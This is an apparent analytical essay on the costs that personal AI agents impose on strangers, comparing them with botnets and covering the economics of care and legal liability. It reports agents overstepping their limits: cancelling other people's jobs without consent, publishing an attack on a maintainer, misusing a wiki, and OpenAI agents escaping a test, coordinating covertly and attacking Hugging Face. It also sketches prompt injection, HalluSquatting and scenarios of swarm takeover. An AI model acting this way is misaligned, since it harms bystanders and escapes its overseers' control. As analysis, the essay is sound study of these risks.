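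| Setting | What people shared | One agent each | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research computing | An overnight budget for AI use | 30% of the best possible result | 64% |
| Software release | Machines that test code before a deadline | 81% of the best possible result | 92% |
| Clinic | A fully booked calendar | 70–71% of urgent patients booked in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 83–85% |
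| Personal assistants | A group meal or trip | One person's special request met about half as often as with a single agent | About twice as often |

The teams failed for different reasons. In the computing setting, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as teams grew from four to sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents instead cancelled or cut back other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall, so overreach can benefit the group while harming the person whose job is cancelled.

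The group-meal scenarios are closest to what personal agents do now. In one, four colleagues shared a $92 dinner budget, and one of them, who had coeliac disease, asked for two gluten-free side dishes so the others could eat properly. In 65% to 77% of runs of scenarios like this, depending on the model, at least one agent made a change that went against such a request. Someone nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47% to 67% of cases.

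Simple rules helped. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed meal and trip bookings with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 bookings succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' score from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. Giving each person a separate agent is therefore not harmful in itself.

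Estimating an external cost would require comparing people who have agents with people who have none, but the study compares many agents with one. Sixteen researchers sharing a budget without agents might do just as badly. The study also used scenarios designed to make people's wishes conflict. On the other hand, the people in them mostly had something in common, such as an employer or a clinic, and somebody could impose a rule on all their agents. Strangers on the open web usually have nobody who can do that.

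Strangers' agents may also get in each other's way because they reason alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running the model Sol completed 6.00 jobs on average with no other information, 7.25 when each agent also received a different number, and 5.12 when all nine received the same number. Different numbers also raised the average for groups running Gemini from 5.04 to 7.25, but did not change Haiku's choices. For some models, giving each agent a different number can therefore help them share a resource better without any agent using less of it.

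### Why better security barely helps

Security measures are meant to stop outsiders from controlling an agent, but in the gym and matplotlib cases, the agents were already working for their owners. A fully updated copy of OpenClaw with a closed control panel could still have removed the same person from the waiting list. MJ Rathbun's owner ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the owner's personal data but not Shambaugh.

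Some controls reduce overreach. The gym's supplier needed to fix the missing check, which was a security flaw. An owner can require approval before an agent publishes something or changes another person's booking. This would probably have stopped the attack on Shambaugh if the owner had read the post. But approval takes time, and that owner had told the agent not to ask.

Securing agents does not reduce congestion, because a secure agent loads pages and files reports just as often as an insecure one. Making agents more capable can even increase the load. For example, curl's maintainers could discard a false report once they realized it was false, but they have to deal with a true one.

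## Is a personal agent like an unpatched machine in a botnet?

Owners of insecure devices were harming strangers online long before anyone ran a personal agent. An attacker can hijack thousands of poorly protected cameras or routers and command them together as a botnet. The owners usually notice nothing, while somebody else's website goes down. Researchers have measured this harm far better than the harm from agents. Whether their figures can help estimate the harm from agents depends on what botnets do and how an agent differs from a camera.

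### How Mirai spread

Mirai, the best-known botnet of household devices, began as a protection racket. In 2016 Paras Jha and Josiah White ran a company that defended servers for the video game Minecraft against DDoS attacks, in which many machines send a site so much traffic that real visitors cannot get through. According to Censys' *Mirai and Its Heirs*, the two men and a third partner, Dalton Norman, built Mirai to launch the attacks that they then offered to stop, and also rented it out.

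In *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, Antonakakis, April and colleagues reconstructed how the botnet worked. An infected device tried random internet addresses until it found another device that accepted remote logins. It then tried ten username and password pairs from a list of 62, many of them factory settings such as "123456". If a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed Mirai. The newly infected device then began its own search while waiting for attack commands.

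Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. It infected about 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. The total settled at 200,000 to 300,000 in September and peaked at 600,000 in late November, when a new variant exploited a flaw in home routers. By the end of February 2017 it had fallen to about 100,000. Antonakakis and colleagues counted more than 15,000 attacks in the last five months of that period. One of them, in October, hit Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and took down Amazon, Twitter and Netflix.

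Mirai did not survive a restart, so any owner could remove it by unplugging the device. But a camera that still had its factory password lasted about three minutes online before Mirai took it over again, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2018).

### What one attack cost the owners

That site had been one of Mirai's first well-known victims. In September 2016 an attack of up to 620 gigabits per second knocked it offline for nearly four days. The attacker had paid a few hundred dollars to rent 24,000 devices, about a tenth of those Mirai controlled at the time. At the attack's peak, each device sent an average of about 26 megabits per second, which many home connections can carry. Akamai, which had been protecting the site for free, dropped it because the traffic was affecting paying customers. Akamai later estimated that continuing would have cost millions of dollars.

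Four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, later estimated that this 77-hour attack cost the owners of the devices involved $323,973.75, or $13.50 per device. In a project called rIoT, they had infected several household devices with a contained copy of Mirai and measured the electricity and data the devices used.

Bandwidth accounted for nearly all of this cost. LIFARS (2018), a security firm, reports the study's figures as more than $4,000 an hour for bandwidth and $0.42 an hour for power. The $0.42 must cover all 24,000 devices together, because at $0.42 per device the electricity alone would have cost about $776,000, more than twice the total. The electricity for the entire attack therefore cost about $32.

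Brian Krebs, who runs KrebsOnSecurity, suspected that $13.50 was too high, since most people do not pay extra for using more data. The researchers agreed that the cost might never appear on an owner's bill, but argued that internet providers still had to supply the bandwidth and would eventually charge everyone more for it. If so, people with secure devices paid part of the $13.50 too, and the owners of the infected devices lost less than that.

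The rIoT figure covers only the owners' loss, not the full cost of the attack. It leaves out what Krebs lost and what a defence would have cost. The Register's *Mirai botnet cost you $13.50 per infected thing, say boffins* (2018) pointed out that an owner's loss was small enough to pass unnoticed. The harm to others was probably several times larger. If protecting the site would have cost $2 million, that would be about $83 per device, or six times the owner's loss.

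The $83 is an average, however, and one careful owner would not have saved Krebs $83. Mirai's operators had plenty of other devices to rent out, so the site would have gone down anyway. Owners could have prevented the attack only if a great many had changed their passwords.

### A hundred dollars of harm for each dollar of spam

Criminals also use botnets to send spam. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide, or about $1 for every $100 of harm. According to a passage quoted in *The economics of spam* (Hern, 2012), the costs include time spent deleting spam, genuine messages lost in junk folders, filtering services, and mail servers with more than five times the capacity otherwise needed.

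The ratio is so high because sending spam is cheap and hardly anyone buys. *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million* (dotat.at) reports that spammers paid $20 to $50 per million emails. In one case, 345 million emails sent through a botnet led to 28 sales (*The Economics of Spam*, Conversable Economist, 2012).

*The Economics of Spam*, a working paper by the same two economists (Reiley and Rao, 2012), estimated that spam costs $100 for each dollar of the spammer's profit. The published version uses revenue instead of profit, which makes its ratio safer to quote. That ratio is probably still too low for the world as a whole, because it divides American costs by worldwide revenue.

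This ratio compares society's loss with the spammer's gain. It leaves out the owner of the hijacked computer, who earns nothing from the spam but gets a good deal of use out of the computer. To decide whether someone should run a personal agent, we need to compare the harm to strangers with the agent's value to its owner. An agent that is worth $25 a month to its owner and does $8 of expected harm has a harm-to-value ratio of about 1 to 3, so multiplying its value by a hundred would greatly overstate the harm.

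The spam figure would be relevant if criminals used hijacked agents to send bulk email. It would be much too high for theft, because a thief gains a large part of what the victim loses. Reiley and Rao put the ratio for spam at about three times that for car theft.

### Aisuru and the limits of a takedown

The botnets of 2026 are much larger than Mirai was. Aisuru, which grew out of Mirai's published code, appeared in 2024. On 19 March 2026 the American authorities seized domains and servers belonging to Aisuru and three other botnets, while Canada and Germany targeted the people running them. The four botnets had infected more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks*. Some of their attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, nearly 50 times the size of the attack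 on Krebs. Their operators sold access to other criminals, and some victims reported losses of tens of thousands of dollars.

The takedown worked briefly. Only 9% of Aisuru's reported command servers stayed active, but within four months the number of reported servers was more than double the number before the takedown. Censys warns that the public can add servers to the database it used, so some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

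Kimwolf, another of the four, broke up into more than 20 competing botnets. The network company Nokia, which took part in the operation, found that the number of devices active in attacks each day rose from about one million to between eight and nine million. Censys blames the recovery on the supply of insecure devices, which arresting operators and seizing servers did little to address.

Many owners could not have fixed their devices even if they had wanted to. The maker of a camera or router usually supplies its software as a single sealed package, so only the maker can repair a faulty component, and makers often stop updating older products. More than 500,000 devices still run Boa, a web server program that its developers abandoned in 2005.

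An attacker who only wants to flood a website has little reason to target personal agents. Even 54,000 exposed OpenClaw panels would add less than 2% to the three million devices in those four botnets. Agents running on rented servers may have faster connections than cameras do, but the connections would have to be very much faster to change this conclusion.

### What the owner stands to lose

A study published by the non-profit Internet Society (2019) distinguished inward threats, which affect the user of a device, from outward threats, which affect other people. A camera in a botnet is mainly an outward threat. An OpenClaw agent with an open control panel is both, since whoever takes it over can rob the owner too. An owner who closes the panel to protect his own money also protects the people he writes to. Self-interest should therefore lead more owners to secure their agents than it did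 with cameras.

It will not always be enough. In the football club example, the treasurer loses little when a thief uses her agent to redirect the fees, but if ten of the forty parents each send $150, they lose $1,500 through this one agent. That is about 18 times the average cost of $83 per device in the attack on Krebs. If she had closed the panel, the parents would have kept all their money, because the thief needed her account in particular. One owner's care can therefore make a real difference to particular people with an agent, but almost none with a camera.

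The number of insecure agents is therefore a poor measure of the danger. Ten thousand agents connected to hobbyists' empty mailboxes may do less harm than a few hundred that belong to treasurers, landlords and family doctors.

### Whether the owner notices

People whose routers belong to a botnet often can't tell unless their own connection suffers, and when it does, someone usually acts. In November 2016, a Mirai attack cut off about 900,000 customers of the German provider Deutsche Telekom, which patched its routers soon afterwards. Nobody had as urgent a reason to repair infected cameras, because the cameras still worked.

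A hijacked agent leaves more evidence than a hijacked computer in a botnet. The owner may find strange messages in the sent folder or a surprising bill from the company that supplies the model. But the owner has to look for these signs, and MJ Rathbun's owner claimed not to have read the agent's attack on the matplotlib maintainer before it went out. A thief who only copies a mailbox may leave nothing an ordinary owner would notice.

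An agent's owner can usually do more about a problem once they know about it. OpenClaw's developers publish updates that anyone can install, and Meta can update Muse directly. Restarting an agent helps less than restarting a camera, though, because a malicious skill or a false instruction saved in the agent's memory will still be there afterward.

### Cheap attacks on similar machines

Mirai needed a list of 62 passwords and very little computing power. Attacking an agent can take almost as few resources. A prompt injection may require only a single email, and HalluSquatting, the attack that exploits invented skill names, starts with registering a name.

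Agents also save the attacker labour. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) argues that one person with enough computing power can now run hacking campaigns that once took whole teams. This matters most for fraud. To deceive forty parents individually, a thief once had to read their messages and write forty replies. An agent that already has the messages can write the replies in minutes.

A simple attack is most useful to an attacker when it works on many machines. The Mirai study found that a handful of manufacturers made a large share of the devices it could identify, so a short list of factory passwords opened many of them. Personal agents are also alike, because many owners run the same software with one of a few leading models. In the HalluSquatting tests, different companies' models nearly always gave the same wrong name for a skill, though the attack as a whole was less reliable than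 a factory password.

This similarity also makes repairs easier. Meta can fix a flaw in Muse for all of Muse's owners at once, which no one could do for the many makes of camera that Mirai infected. But a flaw Meta misses could also affect all of those owners.

Agents may also give malware a better way to reach new victims. Mirai picked addresses at random, and most of its attempts failed. The security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm (a self-spreading program) that could take over WeChat accounts and send itself to their contacts without anyone clicking on anything. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, cites it as an example of what hackers can already do with AI. The worm attacked a chat app rather than agents, but a hijacked agent also has a contact list, and some of those contacts have agents that will read whatever it sends.

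### Harm without a hijacker

A camera with a factory password harms nobody until someone hijacks it, but the agents in the gym and matplotlib cases caused harm while working for their owners. No botnet study covers this kind of harm.

The largest such cases so far come from a company's own agents. Earlier this year, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems turned a nearly abandoned German programmers' wiki into a message board and left about 18,000 posts there, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI had meant the agents only to read from the internet, but they found that the wiki accepted edits through the kind of web request they could make. Researchers have since found at least ten more sites that OpenAI's agents used the same way.

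In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and personal agents do not normally run in groups this large. Still, no outsider had hijacked the agents, and Hugging Face had no part in the test.

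### Who can switch it off

Mirai's victims had no one to contact who could stop the whole botnet. The infected devices belonged to hundreds of thousands of people in many countries, and the manufacturers often had no good way to patch them. Some internet providers probably cleaned up their own networks, since the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 98.5%.

Most personal agents depend on a company that can stop them. Muse runs on Meta's computers, so Meta can shut down any copy of it. An OpenClaw agent runs on its owner's machine, but if it uses a paid model, the model's supplier can cancel the account, leaving the agent unable to choose its next step. Only an agent that runs a downloaded model on its owner's computer is as hard to stop from outside as a hijacked camera.

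This difference was central to a dispute in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the Hugging Face attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay calling for slower AI development. He worried that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet "with a persistent botnet" and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He meant agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's but more capable, not people's personal agents. That period runs from March to September 2027, so it is too early to judge the forecast.

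Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, replied that an ordinary botnet costs little to keep running, whereas a swarm of agents needs models and computing power. The supplier of a commercial model can monitor the swarm and cut it off, while an attacker using an open model has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, similarly told the Associated Press that the most capable models need huge data centres and that few computers in the world could host an escaped copy (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

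Other critics doubted the idea of a takeover itself. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that the internet has too many different networks and technologies for anyone to seize all of it, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Vishal Misra of Columbia University blamed the July attack on OpenAI's extremely lax security. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), the blogger Rod Trent dismissed talk of existential risk as Anthropic's marketing. Anthropic may well benefit from such warnings, but that is little evidence for or against this one.

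Some security experts thought a swarm could do great damage without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security firm Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause "many billions in damage" by breaking into a few widely used software providers. Ortutay recalls that in 2024 a single faulty update from a security firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world, although no attacker was involved. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of new technologies, said an AI system might get around Lee's leash by renting or hacking computers elsewhere, where its original developer could no longer turn it off.

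Lee and Thickstun make a good case against a takeover of the whole internet, but it doesn't refute Madduluri's point. The argument about cost is weaker for personal agents, because someone who hijacks an agent does not need a data centre. The agent already has access to a model, and its owner pays for it. Criminals evidently want this access, since the attackers who reached Symantec's decoy were looking for exposed models to use at other people's expense. The remaining safeguard is the supplier's power to cut the agent off, which works only if the supplier notices in time. In July, 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked another company even though OpenAI was running the models itself.

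### Where the comparison holds

The agent most like an unpatched camera is an OpenClaw agent that runs a downloaded model on a home computer with its control panel open. It takes little effort to attack, many others have the same weakness, and no company can switch it off. Ten years after the Mirai botnet, attackers still get into home devices through factory passwords, despite the publicity and the arrests. More warnings therefore probably won't persuade most owners of these agents to close their panels.

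Muse is different because its owners don't maintain it, and Meta can both repair and stop it. If Muse harms strangers on a large scale, the more likely causes are a flaw that Meta missed, or millions of agents doing what their owners asked.

We could better estimate a personal agent's external cost by starting with the people it can write to and the accounts it can use, then adding the harm it may do while working exactly as its owner intended. Neither $13.50 nor the hundred-to-one ratio measures that cost.

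## Why might owners take too little care?

An owner who does not pay for the harm his agent does to strangers has little reason to prevent it. Two of his choices affect those strangers. One is how much care he takes, meaning the money, time and convenience he gives up to make the agent safer. The other is whether he runs an agent at all, which economists call his activity level. A small model, with invented numbers because nobody has measured the real ones, shows how he can get both choices wrong.

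### Two choices, with invented numbers

Suppose a careless owner has a 10% chance each year of an incident, such as a thief taking over his agent. Care costs $60 a year and cuts that chance to 2%. Each incident costs the owner $500 and strangers $1,500.

| Expected cost per year (invented) | Careless owner | Careful owner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | $0 | $60 |
| Owner's own losses | $50 | $10 |
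| **Private cost** | **$50** | **$70** |
| Strangers' losses | $150 | $30 |
| **Social cost** | **$200** | **$100** |

Taking care would cost the owner $60 a year but reduce his own expected losses by only $40, so he rationally skips it and is $20 better off. But it would reduce everyone's combined expected losses, including his, by $160, which is well worth the $60.

His activity level is also too high. A careless agent costs him $50 a year, so he runs one if it is worth more than $50 to him. Society gains only if the agent is worth more than $100 when he runs it carefully, or more than $200 when he is careless. If a careless agent is worth $80 to him, he comes out $30 ahead, but everyone taken together, including him, is $120 worse off.

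Suppose that an agent's value ranges evenly from nothing to $300 across a group of 300 people. Of these, 250 run an agent, all carelessly, and 150 of those agents do more harm than good. The group and the people they harm would together be $6,250 a year better off if nobody had an agent.

The cost of care will vary in practice. Owners in this model take any precaution that costs less than $40, and precautions that cost more than $160 are not worth taking. Owners skip those that cost between $40 and $160, even though these are worth taking.

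### Why a flat charge fails

A corrective charge equals the expected external cost, which here is $150 for a careless owner and $30 for a careful one. With the charge, an owner's total cost is $200 if he is careless and $100 if he is careful. He therefore takes care and runs an agent only if it is worth more than $100 to him, and both choices are socially efficient. A court that made owners compensate their victims in full would have the same effect.

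A flat charge of $150 on every agent works much less well. Running an agent carelessly then costs its owner $200, and running it carefully costs $220, so owners still skip care. The charge only reduces the number of agents, and some of the people it deters would have been worth having as careful owners. The next table compares the policies for the same 300 people. The net gain is the agents' value to their owners minus the agents' social cost. It excludes the charges, which only move money from one person to another.

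| Policy (invented numbers) | Agents running | Are owners careful? | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | No | −$6,250 |
| Flat charge of $150 | 100 | No | $5,000 |
| $150 if careless, $30 if careful | 200 | Yes | $20,000 |
| Care required, no charge | 230 | Yes | $19,550 |

Requiring care does almost as well as the ideal charge. Under the requirement, 30 agents that are not quite worth their social cost keep running, but the loss from each is small. This depends on care costing everybody $60. If care cost one owner $300, requiring it of him would waste money, whereas under the charge he could pay $150 and stay careless.

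Both policies need someone who can tell careful owners from careless ones. It is easy to detect a control panel left open to the internet, but very hard to detect that an owner approves an agent's actions without reading them.

### What owners pay attention to

Real owners seem to work hard to reduce the costs they pay themselves. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, used a language model to classify 73,093 Reddit posts by people describing their own use of OpenClaw. About 72% mainly concerned whether the agent worked reliably, what it could do on its own, or what it cost. One owner found the agent running 48 paid checks a day just to see whether anything was scheduled. Another set up an alert for messages that used too much text, and was annoyed that the bill kept rising anyway.

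Owners often gave their agents more access. One owner was working on "getting mine a phone number, and access to a debit card". We can't tell from the posts how often owners considered harm to strangers, because the researchers' category for risk covered only harm to the user.

In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) searched another collection of posts, more than 25,000 from OpenClaw forums, and found only 162 that described a concrete security concern. This is weak evidence of carelessness, because an owner who secures his control panel has no reason to post about it. But advice was easy to find, since the comments under those 162 posts contained 543 suggestions, such as isolating the agent or limiting what it could reach.

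### When a neighbour is careless

Some of the people an agent harms run agents themselves, and one owner's carelessness can weaken another's reason to be careful. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) studies this problem using airlines. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

Something similar could happen to two sisters whose agents read each other's messages. If one sister protects her agent, attackers can't reach it directly, but it still accepts messages from her sister's agent, which the attackers may have hijacked. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a direct attack on an unprotected agent, *q* the chance that an unprotected agent passes an attack on to the other sister's agent, and *L* the loss. Assume each sister can suffer the loss only once.

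If her sister's agent is protected, protecting her own saves her *pL*. If her sister's agent is unprotected, she may lose *L* anyway, so protection saves her only *p*(1 − *q*)*L*. With *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.1 and *L* = $1,000, the savings are $200 and $180.

Now suppose protection costs $190. Each sister will buy it if the other does, but not otherwise. It is therefore stable for both to buy or for neither to buy, because neither sister gains by changing her decision alone. Both are better off if they buy, each paying $190 instead of expecting to lose $280 ($200 from direct attacks and $80 from attacks through her sister).

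By Kunreuther and Heal's formula, a fine of just over $10 for being unprotected would be enough to get the sisters out of the bad outcome. Protection would then be the better choice for each sister whatever the other did, so neither would pay the fine. They could also agree to protect themselves. That agreement would be harder to keep if protection cost between $200 and $280. Both would still be better off if both were protected, but each would save money by breaking her promise.

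The more unprotected machines there are in a network, the less an owner gains by protecting her own. If any unprotected machine can infect all the others, an owner with *n* − 1 unprotected neighbours saves only *p*(1 − *q*)^(*n* − 1)*L* by protecting hers. With nine unprotected neighbours, a precaution worth $200 to an isolated owner is worth $77, and with 49 it is worth about $1. In *You Only Die Once*, Heal and Kunreuther (2003) set out when a few owners who protect themselves can lead the rest to do the same.

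This applies only to some losses and some precautions. A thief can empty a savings account only once, but if every fraudulent message takes another hour of the victim's time, the losses add up. Protection then saves the owner the same $200 whatever her sister does.

The choice of precaution matters even more. If one sister requires her own approval for every payment, she blocks both direct attacks and attacks through her sister. This saves her $200 if her sister is protected and $280 if her sister isn't, so her sister's carelessness gives her more reason to take care. Kunreuther and Heal describe the same pattern with vaccines, which people need less when everyone around them is vaccinated. Carelessness is therefore most likely to spread when owners guard against outsiders but let their agents trust each other.

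### When forcing people to patch is a bad idea

Security updates for ordinary software raise a similar problem, and economists have studied it for much longer. In *Network Software Security and User Incentives* (2006), Terrence August and Tunay Tunca compared four policies for users who endanger one another by not installing updates: leaving them alone, requiring them to update, paying them to update, and taxing use of the software.

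For paid software, paying people to update works best when both the security risk and the cost of updating are high. When either is low, not intervening works best. For free software, a tax on use works best unless both the risk and the cost are low, in which case paying people to update is better. Requiring updates is never the best policy. In a 2004 seminar on the work, Tunca and August reported that such requirements generally reduced both the seller's profits and social welfare.

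Owners might take too little care because updates are costly to install and some people get little from the software. August, Dao and Kim (2018) explain in *Market Segmentation and Software Security* that pushing these users to update is inefficient when updating is expensive. Requiring updates also drives users away, according to *Using Software Security Patches*, a Government Technology article based on an interview with Tunca.

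In the invented example, by contrast, requiring care achieved nearly all the possible gain. One reason for the difference is that each owner who pays $60 for care there prevents $160 of expected harm. Another is that the victims could not have protected themselves. The parents who paid a thief through the football club treasurer's agent had no update to install. In August and colleagues' 2018 model, which builds on the earlier work, careless users endanger only other people who haven't updated, so every victim could have escaped by updating. The case against requiring care is therefore fairly strong when owners harm one another, but much weaker when they harm people who have no agent.

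August and colleagues would rather charge people for the right to refuse updates, and sell a cheaper version that updates itself. *Designing User Incentives For Cybersecurity*, an earlier essay proposing the idea, describes the fee as a price for causing additional security risk. Like the charge of $150 or $30, the fee lets people who find updating very burdensome pay instead. But if automatic updates are very little burden to users, the seller's new prices can reduce use of the software so much that society loses overall.

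OpenClaw is free, so its developers have no price to discount. Tunca suggested a flat security fee for free software, which would turn away casual users, who are the least likely to install updates. The flat charge in the invented example likewise reduces the number of careless owners without making anyone more careful.

### Firms that use too much AI

*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) models a firm that chooses how widely to use AI and how much to spend on defending it. Wider use brings more profit but makes a break-in more costly. If potential losses are large enough for the firm to spend anything on defence, its most profitable level of use is θ + μ + 1 − 2√(λθ), where θ is the AI's capability, μ is how well the firm is organised to use it, and λ is how much a break-in damages the firm.

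If outsiders lose *e* dollars for every dollar the firm loses, the best level for society comes from the same formula with λ multiplied by 1 + *e*. Choi's illustration for financial services sets θ and μ at 2, λ at 1.25 and *e* at 1. The firm would choose a level of 4 if there were no security risk and 1.84 when it counts its own losses, but the best level for society is 0.53. A regulator who can limit the firm's use of AI but can't make it spend more on defence should set the limit even lower, at 0.26, because the firm still defends itself as if only its own losses counted, and each unit of use therefore does more harm than it would if the firm also counted outsiders' losses.

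The basic reasoning also applies to individuals, because it requires only that some of the loss falls on other people. The argument for a tighter limit when defence is poor applies to them too. In the invented example, a careful agent has to be worth $100 to justify its harm, and a careless one $200.

Choi's main result is that when potential losses are high and controls are weak, a firm may use AI less as it becomes more capable, because a more capable system gets access to more of the business. This happens only if the firm weighs its own risk correctly and adjusts its defences, so the result is less likely to apply to private owners. They have no security staff to do this, and some of the OpenClaw owners on Reddit were giving their agents more access.

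*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) is a closer match. It models a user, the company that supplies the agent, and the website where the agent uses the user's account. If users have an unconditional right to send agents to the site, the supplier spends too little on safety because it gains only part of the benefit. So strangers may get too little protection even when the owner has few precautions left to take, as with Muse. If the site can instead block any agent it likes, users and suppliers invest too little in useful agents because the site could shut them out afterwards.

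### If owners bear most of the loss

The result in the invented example depends on owners bearing a small share of the harm. An incident does $2,000 of damage, and care lowers its probability by eight percentage points. Spending $60 on care is therefore worthwhile for an owner who would bear more than $750 of the damage, or 37.5%. Above that share, owners will take care without any charge, even if strangers bear more than half of the damage.

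The losses that investigators have confirmed so far fall mostly on the owners of hijacked systems. If the same is true of personal agents, self-interest may lead owners to take much of the care needed. Broader records don't settle how losses are divided between owners and others. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 336 events in which a generative AI agent acted. Of these, 81 (24%) caused actual harm, but that figure counts harm to anybody. It also covers only publicly reported events, so it doesn't measure how often agents in general do harm.

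The average share of losses that owners bear could be misleading, because some precautions protect the owner and others protect other people. An owner may block outside access to his agent's control panel for his own sake, but reading everything the agent wants to publish mainly protects others. Even if owners as a group bear most of the losses, we should therefore expect many to act like MJ Rathbun's owner, who isolated the agent but did not check what it wrote.

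### Owners who misjudge their own risk

Owners may also take too little care because they underestimate the risk to themselves. Suppose an incident would cost the owner $1,000 rather than $500. Taking care would then save him $80 on average, more than the $60 it costs. But if he believes incidents are half as likely as they really are, he expects to save only $40 and doesn't take care. Accurate information would correct his mistake, but it wouldn't change the decision of the original owner, who would lose $500 and correctly expects to save $40.

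*Are You Sure?* (2026), a user study, provides some evidence of such mistakes. Of its participants, 97% trusted AI agents to do tasks correctly and about 75% felt sure they could spot problems, but only 24% noticed the first security warning. Participants with bad past experiences of AI were just as overconfident as the rest.

Letting an agent act without asking can be a sensible choice, however. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports, 80 of which involved users who had done this. The alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session. Answering 200 prompts once a week, at five seconds each, takes an owner about 14 hours a year. At $15 an hour, that time costs over $200, more than the $160 that care saves everyone in the invented example. Requiring this kind of care would be wasteful, even counting strangers' losses.

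The prompts may not improve safety much either. In 31 of the reports, they did not give users enough information to judge what they were approving. Software professionals have similar difficulties. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) reports, based on interviews and a survey, that how closely they watch an agent depends partly on how tired they are and how much time they have.

Cheaper precautions would help with both problems. Every owner in the invented example would take care if it cost $39 instead of $60, even without a charge or a rule. Tunca likewise thought the most practical remedy for paid software was for companies to make updates more reliable and easier to install.

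### Benefits to strangers

Agents can also benefit strangers, for example by finding flaws in widely used software. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, security researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find 50 real bugs in curl. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, soon fixed 22 of them, and Willison, in *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*, counted 49 completed code changes. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), Stenberg describes a report, produced with Anthropic's Mythos model, that explained about twenty bugs well and had hardly any false alarms. He writes that curl was getting better because of it.

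Anyone who uses curl benefits from these fixes, and few users pay for the software. But the same reports add to maintainers' work, at curl and other projects. When Stenberg wrote on LinkedIn that good reports were increasing, maintainers of the widely used projects glibc, Vim and Node.js agreed, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*.

These examples involve a security researcher and an AI company. Most personal agents handle shopping and email, which probably benefits strangers much less. An agent that finds its owner a cheaper flight mostly moves money from the airline to the owner, so the saving doesn't count as a benefit to society.

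Suppose each agent also does $40 of good for strangers every year. The right charge for careless owners would fall from $150 to $110, and careful owners would receive $10 instead of paying $30. More people should then run agents, since an agent run carefully would have to be worth only $60 to its owner. The gap between the two rates would still be $120, because an agent does the same good whether or not its owner is careful. That would change only if the precautions stopped the agent from doing good, for example if an owner kept it from reading code in which it would have found flaws.

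## Who should pay when a personal agent harms a stranger?

If courts made owners compensate the people their agents harm, owners would have the same reasons to take care as under a corrective charge, and nobody would have to estimate the harm in advance. Tort law, the set of rules on when one person must pay for a loss they cause another, already requires this of careless drivers. How well it would work for personal agents depends on what victims have to prove and how often they can identify the agent's owner.

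### The possible defendants

When a thief hijacks an agent, he is the most to blame, but victims rarely find him. That leaves five others who could pay. The owner decided to run the agent and gave it access to accounts. The developer of the agent software chose its default settings, such as whether its control panel accepts connections from the whole internet. The model provider trained the model that chooses the agent's actions. Whoever wrote a skill, an add-on for the agent, may have been careless or malicious. The operator of a system the agent misused, such as a gym's booking software, may have left out a basic check.

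A person harmed by Muse has one obvious company to sue, Meta. If the agent is OpenClaw, the possible defendants may include a private owner, the developers of a free program, a model company and an unknown person on ClawHub. Courts can divide the damages by each party's share of the fault. They can also hold several parties each liable for the full amount and let them settle the shares among themselves, so the victim can collect from whichever one has money.

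Some scholars would make the agent itself liable. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) rejects this because lawmakers would have to define what an agent may legally do, give it assets of its own to pay from, and appoint a human to represent it. Someone would also have to provide those assets, so lawmakers would still have to decide who pays.

### What a victim has to prove

A loss stays with the person who suffers it unless a legal rule shifts it to someone else. The most general such rule is negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and harmed her as a result.

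The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A defendant is negligent if he skips a precaution whose cost, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, times its size, L. In the invented example of owners' choices, care costs $60 a year and cuts strangers' expected losses by $120, from $150 to $30, so an owner who skips it is negligent.

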